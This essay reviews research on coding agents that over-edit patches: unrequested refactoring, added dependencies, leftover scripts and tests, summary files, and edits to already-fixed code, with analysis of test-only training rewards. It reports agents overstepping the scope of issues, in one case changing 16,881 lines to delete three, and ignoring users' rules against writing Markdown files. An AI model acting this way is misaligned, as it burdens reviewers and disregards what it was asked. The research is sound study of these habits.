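Refactoring changes how code is organized without changing what it does. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in patches for 128 Java issues in which nobody had asked for refactoring. They ran RefactoringMiner, which recognizes more than 100 types of refactoring, on 3,691 patches by agents and 128 by developers.

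Agents refactored less often than developers. The program found tangled refactoring in 21.43% of agents' patches and 36.72% of developers'. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch, compared with 1.75 for developers. Agents' most common refactoring was naming part of a long expression, while developers' was a bigger change, moving a block of code into its own method.

Matching each agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same issue gives a better idea of how much refactoring was avoidable:

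| Who refactored | Share of agents' patches |
| --- | --- |
| Both the agent and the developer | 10.78% |
| Only the agent | 10.65% |
| Only the developer | 25.52% |
| Neither | 53.05% |

In the second row, an agent reorganized code while working on an issue that a developer had fixed without reorganizing any. The comparison favours agents somewhat, because the developers' patches are all accepted solutions, while the agents' patches include failed attempts, some of which may never have reached the point where refactoring would help.

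After adjusting for task difficulty, model, framework and patch size, Tian and colleagues also found that Java patches with tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling. That would reduce a 50% chance of compiling to about 30%. They found no significant link between refactoring in general and solving the issue. However, refactorings that changed methods were associated with lower odds of both compiling and solving the issue, while those that removed something were associated with higher odds of both.

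For example, an issue in the library jackson-databind required a new, three-parameter version of a method called `deserialize`. Most of the successful solutions added it beside the existing version, as the developer had. Qwen2.5-72B, running in the framework Agentless, instead added the third parameter to the existing method. Java requires the class to provide the two-parameter version, so the program no longer compiled. Method changes could plausibly cause failures directly, as here, but the overall association could also arise because weak attempts tend both to make unneeded changes and to break things.

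Tian and colleagues then had two language models judge whether each refactoring was necessary for the fix and whether it was safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 46% of the refactorings unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 58% unnecessary. Among patches that contained refactoring, 71.28% had at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring according to DeepSeek, and 50.44% did according to Gemini. Those are about 15% and 11% of all 3,691 patches.

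The patches were written by 12 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Fewer than one in five of the patches that Tian and colleagues later tried to repair compiled initially. Current agents fail far less often, so the link with compilation may be weaker now. The study also covers only Java.

### Reformatting

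There is little evidence on reformatting. Goel and colleagues classify 5% of agents' extra edits on SWE-bench Verified as changes to comments, documentation inside the code or formatting. That is probably an undercount, because they group reformatted lines next to a fix with the fix and count them as code. Zhu and colleagues ignore formatting altogether.

The other evidence concerns badly formatted new code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), people revised 214 of the agents' pull requests before merging them, and 50 of those (23.4%) needed style corrections. Typical problems were wrong names, unused imports and warnings from a linter, a program that checks code against a project's style rules. These figures show that agents often miss a project's conventions, but not how often they reformat existing lines without being asked, which would add far more noise to a diff.

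### New dependencies

A dependency is an outside package that a project needs in order to run or be tested. Adding one takes a single line in a file called a manifest, but the package may depend on others, and someone has to keep them all up to date.

Two studies of the same collection of GitHub pull requests report very different counts. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 345 of 26,760 agents' pull requests, or 1.3%. The share was 6.1% for C#, 2.8% for Python, 0.2% for Go and 0.1% for TypeScript. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, partly because a few set up new projects. Most of the commonly added packages were for testing and other development work, so they would not affect the finished program. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add few packages because they have trouble installing them.

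Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. About 24,000 of the changes (45%) were additions, more than eleven times Twist and Zhang's total. Singla and colleagues cover seven package systems, while Twist and Zhang cover four languages, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both studies extract dependencies by matching text patterns in diffs, which can easily miss or miscount them. Twist and Zhang's TypeScript figure, 9 of 7,480 pull requests, looks especially low because TypeScript projects rely heavily on small packages.

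Neither count is evidence that agents add more packages than people do. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents average 1.6 dependency changes per pull request and people average 9.6. A few very large pull requests could distort both averages, though, and the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A corrected version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Over a third of the agents' vulnerable versions would need a major upgrade to fix, compared with 13% of people's. Major upgrades often require changes elsewhere in the project.

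Nobody knows yet how many of the new packages were unnecessary, because the pull requests don't show whether the project could have done without them. Singla and colleagues have proposed a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, to find out. In one planned task, an agent must repair a project's date parsing when a suitable package is already installed. The agent passes if it uses that package, and fails if it adds another one or writes its own parser.

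## Scratch scripts, tests and summary documents left in the repository

Agents also add new files to a project, such as scripts to trigger a bug, tests for their fix, and documents that describe what they did. A stray file is easier to spot in a diff and delete than an extra guard inside a function. A maintainer has little use for an old reproduction script but may well want to keep the test.

### Leftover scripts on the 2025 leaderboard

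The largest count comes from Luo and colleagues, who checked patches from 28 leaderboard systems by hand for test edits and reproduction scripts. They found one or both in 1,397 of 7,783 patches, or 18%. Five systems produced 78% of the affected patches in late 2025. Zai's system, which runs the model GLM-4.6, had 320 affected patches out of 341 passing ones, and all 201 patches from SWE-agent with the model SWE-agent-LM-32B were affected. OpenHands with GPT-5 had only 6 out of 359, and the median system had 7.

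The count doesn't separate scripts from tests, a distinction that matters a lot to reviewers, but the number of edited files gives a hint. Zai's patches touched about six times as many files as the developers' patches, and SWE-agent-LM-32B's touched about four times as many. A regression test (a test that keeps a fixed bug from coming back) usually goes into one existing file, so several extra files per bug look more like scratch work.

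Files like these distort average patch size because most bug fixes are short. Suppose the developer fixes `parse_date` with two lines, and an agent writes the same two lines but leaves a 60-line script behind. Its patch has 62 lines, 31 times as many as the developer's. If the agent does this in one task out of ten and matches the developer's patch size in the other nine, its patches average (9 × 1 + 31)/10 = 4 times the length of the developer's. A table would list them as 300% larger on average, although nine of the ten were the same size.

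On average, Zai changed about 152 times as many lines as the developers did (15,143% more). Luo and colleagues warn that for the systems with the most leftover files, the raw number of changed lines overstates how much production code a reviewer has to consider.

Five of the entries use SWE-agent with different models, which gives a rough idea of how much the model matters:

| Model running in SWE-agent | Passing patches | With test or script edits | Share | Average lines changed, relative to developers |
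| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 312 | 10 | 3% | +276% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 333 | 43 | 13% | +691% |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 33 | 28% | +466% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 168 | 136 | 81% | +1,009% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 201 | 201 | 100% | +4,462% |

The share fell from 81% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rose to 13% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer models didn't always leave fewer files. The comparison is imperfect because the entries probably date from different times and used different versions of SWE-agent, whose prompts may have changed.

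### Clean-up steps in the harness

SWE-agent's tools can put every new file in the project folder into the patch, so its developers gave the agent a chance to tidy up first. When the agent runs the submit command, the harness can hold the patch back and reply with a review message, which contains the full diff and four steps:

1. Run the reproduction script again if the code has changed since the last run.
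2. Remove the reproduction script.
3. Restore any modified test files to their original state.
4. Run the submit command again to confirm.

*ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, lists this message among its settings. *OS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents port software between operating systems, uses nearly the same wording, so the message was still in use in October 2026.

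It isn't clear which of the 2025 leaderboard entries used the message. If SWE-agent-LM-32B received it, the message had no visible effect, since every passing patch still contained test or script edits. The wording doesn't indicate that the harness checks whether the agent deleted anything before accepting the second submit command. The message also mentions only scripts and tests, so an agent could follow all four steps and still submit a `SUMMARY.md`.

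*Lean4Agent* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Its agent prompt restricts the patch to the source files that the agent modified to fix the issue, and excludes reproduction files, helper scripts and any tests the agent created. Earlier, the same prompt recommends writing a reproduction script. The agent therefore makes the scratch file because the harness's designers asked for one, and a leftover script means only that the agent skipped the last part of its instructions.

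Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that its models use new files, especially Python scripts, as a temporary scratchpad, and that this can improve results in coding. It therefore doesn't advise against scratch files, but suggests that users who want fewer left behind instruct the model to remove them at the end of the task.

### Why the 2026 count is so much lower

Goel and colleagues report that scratch scripts and debugging prints almost never remain in passing patches from Copilot CLI. They traced each piece of a patch to the step that wrote it. Steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or probing produced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units, and these were in 55 of 6,728 patches. Only 33 of the 154 came from reproducing the bug, and most of the rest were leftover experiments inside the code.

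GPT-6.1 Sol labeled most of the steps, and nobody checked its labels by hand, but labeling errors probably didn't cause many scripts to be missed. A fixed rule labels any new file that the agent runs within three steps as a reproduction. When a second model relabeled 10,000 steps, it most often disagreed by calling a step a fix where GPT-6.1 Sol had called it a reproduction, so it would have found even fewer leftovers.

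File names are a bigger problem because Goel and colleagues sort files partly by name. A forgotten `reproduce_bug.py` counts as code, but a forgotten `test_bug.py` counts as a test. Their patches contain 2,023 test units in files that SWE-bench's grading doesn't reset. Many of these are surely proper tests that the agent put in a different file from the developer's, but any scratch script with a test-like name would be among them. The number of leftover scripts could be from a few dozen to about 2,000. I think the low end is more likely to be wrong than the high end is to be right, but even 2,000 would be fewer than one script for every three patches.

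The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Luo and colleagues count tests and scripts together, and 81.5% of the Copilot CLI patches edit a test file. By the 2025 definition, the 2026 agents would rank close to Zai's system. Agents now seem to leave fewer scratch scripts but many more tests, at least in this harness.

The choice of patches explains less of the difference between the two studies. Both cover only passing patches for SWE-bench Verified, so neither can show what agents leave behind when they fail. But the leaderboard includes small models trained specially for the benchmark, while Goel and colleagues tested mostly frontier models from 2026. Two of those small models, SWE-agent-LM-32B and EntroPO's 30-billion-parameter model, were among the worst for extra files.

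Better models and better harnesses could both have reduced the number of scripts, but nobody has run the 2025 systems' models in Copilot CLI, so it isn't known how much each contributed. Agents can also avoid creating a file by passing a few lines of code straight to Python on the command line. Goel and colleagues mention that their agents checked fixes this way and also with temporary scripts, which the agents deleted afterward.

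### Tests that agents add

Tests make up 61% of agents' extra edits on SWE-bench Verified and 26% on DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Verified, all 377 of GPT-6.1 Sol's patches edit tests, compared with 396 of 424 from Claude Opus 5.5 and 45 of 367 from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Not all of this should count as excess, since the developers also changed tests in every pull request behind SWE-bench. Restoring the test files before submission, as SWE-agent's review message instructs, does no harm on a benchmark that resets them anyway, but in a real pull request it could remove test changes the maintainers would have asked for.

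The planted bugs described earlier give some idea of what the tests are worth. Each bug was a small change to the patched code, such as a deleted statement, a different number or a reversed comparison. A set of tests caught the bug if a test that had passed before now failed:

| Tests | Share of 1,962 planted bugs caught |
| --- | --- |
| The project's existing tests, in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
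| The tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's task tests | 77.1% |
| The agent's edited test files as a whole | 79.7% |

The task tests include the ones that the developer wrote for the fix, so the agents' tests come fairly close to a professional standard. The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Agents' tests also caught 102 (22.7%) of the bugs that the task tests missed. These results cover 271 tasks. Goel and colleagues had to drop another 116, mostly because the software environments for three large projects didn't match.

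The tests caught 73.2% of the bugs planted in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. In patches that contained both unneeded code and test edits, 37.8% of the test units referred to names that appear only in the unneeded code. In the date example, such a test might check that `parse_date(5)` raises a `TypeError`. The issue didn't require this type check, and a developer who later removes it will have to work out why the test fails.

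A reviewer also wants to know whether a new test detects the original bug, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. Only 8.7% of the patches with test edits have a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it. The figure is 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. In about half of the patches, the agent wrote all its surviving tests after the last needed change to the code. A test written that late can pass without checking anything relevant. For example, a test checking that `parse_date` still reads an ordinary date would also have passed on the broken version.

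The other tests may still be useful despite the low figure, since an agent may have seen the bug in a scratch script before it wrote the test. The reviewer can check whether a new test detects the bug by running it on the old code. A short test that fails on the old code, checks the behaviour in the issue and sits in the project's usual test file is easy to accept. A test that repeats an existing one or checks a feature nobody requested adds maintenance work, even if it passes.

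### Documents that describe the work

Complaints about unrequested documents cluster in late 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, a thread from around October on the code editor Cursor's forum, one user got five Markdown (`.md`) files from a single request, despite a rule against them. On November 27, *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md* (Rubanskyi, 2025) described the same behavior in Atlassian's agent Rovo Dev. For changes of around 20 lines, the agent sometimes wrote two or three documents of more than 60 lines each, nearly duplicating what it had already printed on the screen.

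Another Cursor thread, *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, has the most detailed example. After changing how an app handled notifications, Sonnet 4.5 produced a summary, an account of the implementation, a set of flowcharts, a template reference and a deployment guide, none of which the user wanted. Another participant had to stop Claude Haiku 4.5 by hand because it kept writing files with names like `FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md`.

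The companies didn't dispute these reports. In the second Cursor thread, a reply on the team's behalf called the behaviour a known issue with Claude models. An Atlassian employee answered Rubanskyi the same day, saying the team would prioritize changes. Rubanskyi suspected Rovo Dev's system prompt, but the model is the more likely cause because users of different products made the same complaint about it.

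Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Claude Code's system prompt used to forbid planning, decision and analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic dropped this rule for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, along with more than 80% of the prompt, because it judged that newer models could decide for themselves. Its coding evaluations showed no measurable loss, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they count leftover documents.

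The files can be useful to the agent because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and notes in a file survive when the harness clears or shortens the conversation. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (timkellogg.me, 2025) relays Cognition's account of having to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, for Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model wrote its thoughts and observations to files. Anthropic recommends keeping progress notes in a file such as `progress.txt` for work that outlasts one conversation. One participant in the October thread defended the long Markdown files for the same reason, and kept a project journal for Claude to read in later sessions.

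That defence works for a journal that someone maintains, but much less well for five reports on one small change. The reports also tend to end up in the wrong place. *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (2025), a developer's post from December, complains that agents put files with capitalized names in the project's top folder, where people commit them by accident and they pile up.

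All of this evidence is anecdotal, and people who never saw an unrequested `SUMMARY.md` had no reason to post about it on a forum. The reports show that the behaviour occurred in several products and that the makers knew of it, but not how often it occurred. There seems to be no published count of unrequested summary files, although one would be fairly easy to make, since a diff lists every new file by name.

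The nearest measurement comes from Goel and colleagues, who class 13% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified as documentation. That is roughly 2,500 units in 6,728 patches, or about 37 per 100 patches. The number of summary files must be lower, because the category also includes changelog entries and edits to existing manuals, which many projects expect with a fix. So several documents per small change, as the forum users described, can't have been typical of these agents. But Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the complaints, wasn't among the 18 they tested.

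## Whether test-only rewards cause these habits

A common explanation for over-editing is that training rewards a patch only for passing tests. In the weak form of this claim, tidy and bulky patches earn the same reward if they pass, so training doesn't correct a model that already adds too much. In the strong form, extra code helps patches pass, so training makes the habit worse. The weak form follows almost directly from how the training works. The evidence for the strong form is mixed, and test rewards alone can't explain where all of these habits began.

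### How the reward treats bulky patches

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one bug, three of which pass:

| Attempt | Excess edit distance | Task tests | Reward | Reward minus group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| D | n/a | Fail | 0 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 3/4 = 0.75. Attempt C has twenty times the excess of attempt A, but both get the same score. If D had also passed, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, even if some patches were untidy.

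Training can still discourage excess indirectly, because extra code sometimes breaks a test. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three of four tidy ones pass but only two of four bulky ones do. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625. Relative to that, tidy attempts score 0.75 − 0.625 = +0.125 on average, and bulky ones score 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Training therefore makes bulky patches rarer, although the reward never measures size. It would make them more common if they passed more often than tidy ones.

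If over-editing is unrelated to passing tests, training barely changes the habit. That would explain why over-editing persists but not how it started. The explanation also assumes that the reward depends only on tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on agents that keep working on impossible tasks, describes rewards for passing task tests as one part of how coding agents learn. Companies rarely publish the full training mix for their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training ignores patch size.

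The obvious experiment is to train a model on test results alone and measure its excess before and after. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model this way and found an excess of 0.189 in its passing repairs afterward, but they don't report its excess on the same tasks before training.

### Whether extra code helps a patch pass

Extra code could plausibly help an agent pass the task tests, because the agent can't see them and they may check cases the issue doesn't mention. In the date example, the issue mentions only an empty string, but a hidden test might also try `None`. Suppose that handling both raises the chance of passing from 60% to 63%, and that half of all attempts handle both. The average pass rate is then 61.5%. Relative to that average, attempts with the extra handling score +0.015 on average and the others score −0.015. This difference is small, but its effect could add up over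 many thousands of tasks. The effect would be stronger if training tasks often had tests that check details the description never mentions, a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

Removal tests can't rule out that test-only rewards cause these habits. Of every 63 passing patches with the extra handling, 60 would have passed without it. A removal test would show the handling to be unneeded in those 60, even though training had favoured it.

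Researchers have instead looked at whether more successful models and systems produce more excess, with conflicting results:

| Study | What it compared | More successful models or systems have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Changed lines, 28 leaderboard systems | Somewhat larger patches |
| Goel and colleagues | Code necessity, 18 models on SWE-bench Verified | About the same share of unneeded code |
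| Goel and colleagues | Code necessity, 17 models on DeepSWE | More unneeded code |
| Zhu and colleagues | Excess edit distance, 50 model settings on single functions | Much less excess |

The more successful systems on the leaderboard wrote larger patches, and a few extreme systems don't account for the difference. The median system among the 12 that solved the most tasks changed about 130% more lines than developers, and the median among the bottom 12 changed about 79% more. But patch sizes in the two groups overlap a great deal. A random patch from the top group is larger, relative to the developer's, than a random patch from the bottom group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. By the same measure, patches from systems that revise their work repeatedly are larger than patches from those that don't about 60% of the time. Luo and colleagues describe these results only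 as associations. Their line counts also include tests and scratch scripts, which can't help a patch pass the hidden tests.

The results for code alone depend on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision is −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to +0.05, which is consistent with no relation. On DeepSWE the correlation is −0.59, but part of this could arise because stronger models solve harder tasks, which may lead to more surplus code. To account for this, Goel and colleagues compared each model with the average for the same tasks, and the correlation remained fairly strong at −0.52.

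Even so, a model can do well on DeepSWE without writing much unneeded code. Of the seven models that resolved more than 64% of its tasks, five had lower necessity precision than the average model on the same tasks, but Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 had higher precision. The 17 models also come from only four companies. If one company's models happen to both solve more tasks and write more unneeded code, they can produce a correlation without either trait causing the other.

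In single functions, by contrast, model settings with higher pass rates tended to have less excess. The ten with the highest pass rates averaged about 0.09, while the ten with the lowest averaged about 0.31. These bugs are small and have a known fix, so extra handling is probably less likely to help than on a task that adds a feature.

None of these comparisons can establish that test rewards cause excess, because the finished products differ in many ways at once. A stronger model may have had different pretraining data, more training of every kind and a style that its makers chose deliberately. A system that revises patches has more chances to repair a mistake and to add something. It may also revise mainly when a bug is hard. To separate these causes, someone would have to train copies of one model that differ only in their reward.

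An experiment that changed the patches themselves gives somewhat better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues asked the same models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. If the extra code had been helping patches pass on these tasks, the pass rate should have fallen. The request may also have helped models focus on the bug, so the gain isn't necessarily due to smaller edits.

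For whole projects, Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten finished patches from four systems. The model turned 121 failing patches into passing ones and broke 93 that had passed. Because it could also correct mistakes, these numbers don't isolate the effect of size either, but they don't suggest that many patches passed because they were long.

One leaderboard entry, DeepSWE, is an agent trained with reinforcement learning (a later benchmark has the same name). Its patches changed 70% more lines than the developers' patches did, well below the median of 122% more. This is only one system, and there is no figure for the same model before training, but it shows that this kind of training doesn't always lead to unusually large patches.

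Overall, the evidence is against the insurance explanation for small, local bugs. For longer tasks that add features, the DeepSWE correlation leaves it open.

### Other possible causes

Insurance also can't explain most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, because most are tests and documentation, which don't affect the grade. Writing a test may help an agent find a mistake before it submits, so training could reinforce the writing. Leaving the test in the patch neither raises nor lowers the reward. A summary document that an agent writes after its last test run can't help even indirectly. Test rewards may allow such documents to persist, but something else must have made models start writing them.

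Preference training is one possible cause. People or other models compare two answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred one. A judge reading replies in a chat may well prefer the one that explains more and handles more cases. Zhu and colleagues describe over-editing in similar terms, as if the model had treated the request as one for robust code. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but no published experiment seems to have varied the preference data and counted unneeded edits. Preference training can also have the opposite effect, as when Luo and colleagues used developers' concise patches as the preferred answers to teach their model to shorten patches without breaking them.

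Models also learn from developers' commits during pretraining, and these often mix other work into a bug fix. A model that imitates such commits would learn that a fix normally comes with other edits. This fits the finding that agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code when measured by the task tests. It explains less well why an agent would respond to an off-by-one error with 60 lines of validation and type conversion, which developers don't usually do, or why agents mix refactoring into their fixes less often than developers do.

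Harness prompts cause some scratch files, since several include an instruction to write a reproduction script. They account for much less of the extra production code. On DeepSWE, Goel and colleagues compared patches from Copilot CLI with patches by the same models in Codex CLI and Claude Code. Average necessity precision differed by less than 0.01 between harnesses and by far more between models.

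### Where unneeded code enters the patch

The remaining possible cause is the agent's search for a fix. Mathai and colleagues argue that agents try an idea, run the tests, try another, and leave traces of earlier attempts because nothing gives them a reason to clean up. Goel and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trace 83% of unneeded code units to steps that wrote the fix, 11% to steps that revised it, and only 3.9% to debugging steps.

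Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies treat a failed attempt. Suppose an agent first tries to fix `parse_date` by changing the code that calls it. The test still fails, so the agent edits `parse_date` itself and leaves the first change in place. Mathai and colleagues consider the leftover change a remnant of the search. Goel and colleagues label a step as debugging only if the agent was gathering information or testing a guess. If the agent meant the change as its solution, they count the step as a fix, whether or not it worked. They also assign each unit to the last step that touched it, so an experiment that the agent later refined into part of the fix counts as a fix.

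Counting revisions as debugging would raise the debugging share from 3.9% to 14.8%. That would still leave out failed first attempts, which make up an unknown part of the 83%. The published breakdown doesn't separate fix steps that passed the next test run from those that failed it, although the recorded trajectories should make it possible to do so.

Other details suggest that abandoned attempts are only part of the story. In the Linux kernel example from Mathai and colleagues, the agent made three attempts and left four unneeded edits. Two came from the failed attempts, but the other two came from the successful one, alongside the three lines that fixed the bug. The study's totals show a similar mixture. Its method first tries to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, and then tries smaller pieces:

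| Harness | Patch length removed as whole attempts | Patch length removed in total | Whole attempts as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% | 50% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% | 31% |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% | 50% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% | 67% |

So roughly a third to two thirds of the removable lines belonged to attempts that the patch didn't need at all. The rest were in attempts that also contributed something necessary. Even the first group may include some edits that weren't failed ideas, such as a guard the agent added after the fix already worked.

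Goel and colleagues find that code from revisions is unneeded only slightly more often than code from the first fix, 29% compared with 25%. The difference should be much larger if leftovers from earlier attempts were the main source of unneeded code. Most of the excess doesn't come from polishing a working patch either. In about 3,000 attempts where the agent kept editing after all its own tests had passed, stopping at that point reduced the number of code units by only 2%, so most of the excess was already there.

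The studies also cover different work. Fixing a kernel bug may take several rounds of testing, and the check is a script that triggers the crash, so code that serves any other purpose can be removed. Only about a tenth of the code units from Copilot CLI on SWE-bench Verified came from revision steps, so those agents had fewer failed attempts to leave behind. Mathai and colleagues also applied their method to 327 SWE-bench Verified patches by SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and found nothing to remove in 237. Of the lines they did remove, half were in reproduction scripts and 11.5% were source code.

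Searching for a fix and test-only rewards can both contribute to these habits. The search can produce unneeded code and files, and a reward that depends only on tests gives the agent no reason to remove them. But much of the unneeded code is added with the working fix, so an agent that cleaned up perfectly after every failed attempt would still over-edit.

### Tasks that need no change

An edit to code that already works is the clearest sign of a habit that training might have caused. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built the FixedBench benchmark to look for such edits. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developer's fix before the agent started. The agent still received the original bug report, and the fix was visible as the latest commit. The right response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could add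 tests or documentation.

Five models, each in its maker's own harness, changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the request made a large difference in further tests with two of them:

| State of the code | Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Fixed | Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
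| Fixed | Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Fixed | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Wrongly or partly fixed | Bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Wrongly or partly fixed | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 81.3% | 93.6% |

A high percentage is good in the first four rows and bad in the last two, where the code still needed a repair.

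Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the unnecessary edits come from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because every SWE-bench-style task has at least one test that fails on the original code, so an empty patch always earns 0. In the four-attempt example, an empty patch would score −0.75, like the failing attempt, and its score can never rise above zero. Training therefore discourages submitting nothing, while it doesn't favor either a tidy patch or a bulky one if both pass. This gives a stronger reason to expect unnecessary edits than to expect bulky patches.

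The agents' behaviour fits this explanation in some ways. Many edited the code without first trying to reproduce the bug, and some still edited it after finding that someone had already fixed the bug. In one case described in a blog post by ETH SRI, the research group behind the benchmark, GLM-5 found the earlier fix, then edited unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist. More reasoning effort didn't significantly help GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that the problem isn't a lack of reasoning.

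But a simple urge to produce a patch can't explain the last two rows of the table. For those rows, the researchers applied a faulty patch from a weaker model to 150 tasks. Given only the bug report, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini left the broken code alone in 71% and 77% of cases, more often than they left correct code alone. They resolved only 8.7% and 5.3% of these tasks, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% when they started from the same projects without the faulty patch. The agents seem to have taken a recent fix as evidence that the fix worked. When the researchers removed the project history and the ready-made test environment from the correctly fixed tasks, Sonnet left the code alone in 50% of cases instead of 65%. So the agents respond to evidence about whether a change is needed, but they often judge it badly.

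When one sentence in the instructions allowed models to submit an empty patch, they did so in 80% or 90% of cases, and their success on ordinary bugs didn't noticeably fall. A model that had learned never to submit an empty patch wouldn't change that much because of one sentence. More likely, the models treat a bug report as a request for a change unless someone offers an alternative. Reinforcement learning on bug fixes could have taught them this, but so could any training that rewards doing what the user asks.

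An earlier comparison by ETH SRI points toward the broader cause. On a different set of 235 already-fixed tasks, no model scored significantly above 50%. The models' scores followed their tendency to push back on nonsensical requests, which another benchmark measures with more general questions, rather than their coding ability on SWE-bench. The rates depend heavily on the set-up, though. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of those tasks, compared with 60.5% on FixedBench.

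Training that never rewards an empty patch therefore likely contributes to the FixedBench results, but probably doesn't fully explain them. One could test this by adding already-fixed tasks to a model's training and rewarding it for leaving the code unchanged. The training would also need tasks with a faulty fix already in place. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by looking for a recent commit that mentions the issue, without checking whether the bug is gone.

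## What reviewers and maintainers do with oversized patches

Maintainers rarely cite size when they reject an agent's pull request. If a patch is too large, some ask the author to shorten it, some reject it for another fault, and many close it without comment. METR asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed the task tests, and the maintainers rejected about half. Poor code quality was a common reason, but the study doesn't separate excess code from other quality problems.

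### What an extra edit costs a reviewer

In the date example, the agent submitted a fix, a type check, a log line and a new variable name. A reviewer can check the fix in a minute or two. The type check takes longer, because the reviewer has to find out whether any caller passes something other than text, and what happened to those calls before. The log line might write users' data to a file. The new name is safe only if the agent changed it everywhere. Leaving the extra parts unreviewed would be risky, since most of the unneeded code in agents' patches changes what the program does.

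Extra edits also stay in the project's history. Git records which commit last changed each line, and developers look there to find out why the line exists. Anyone who looks up the renamed variable will find a commit about empty dates. If the fix proves wrong and someone undoes the commit, that also removes the type check, even if other code now relies on it. Refactoring bundled with a fix can also conflict with other people's work. Earlier research that Tian and colleagues summarize found refactoring in 22% of merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines. Those conflicts tended to be more complicated than others.

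Long before coding agents, researchers had linked the size of a change to whether and how quickly a project accepts it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 developers how they handle pull requests written by AI. Their willingness to review these depended on a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They didn't reject AI-written work on principle. The paper calls the work left to the reviewer when nobody has supplied the reasons, testing or ownership "reviewability debt". These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which may differ from what they do when many pull requests are waiting.

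### Two small requests that grew

Tian and colleagues describe two real pull requests in which an agent did far more than the issue required. The first issue was to remove three lines of dead code (code that never runs), but the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. No reviewer can realistically check that many lines for the sake of a deletion they could have approved almost at a glance. The project's developers compared the result to a buffer overflow, a serious security flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

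The second task was to raise a timeout so that an unreliable test would stop failing. The agent made this small change but also added defensive code and refactoring. The reviewer replied that test code didn't need defensive checks and asked for the "absolute minimum" of changes. The developers insisted that the extra code be removed before the patch could proceed.

Tian and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens. The second case is probably closer to everyday experience. The project still wanted the fix, and a reviewer needed a round of comments to bring the patch back to the scope of the issue.

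### METR's merge study

The best controlled evidence comes from a study that Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR published in March 2026. They recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub as usual, accepting each patch or requesting changes, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written it.

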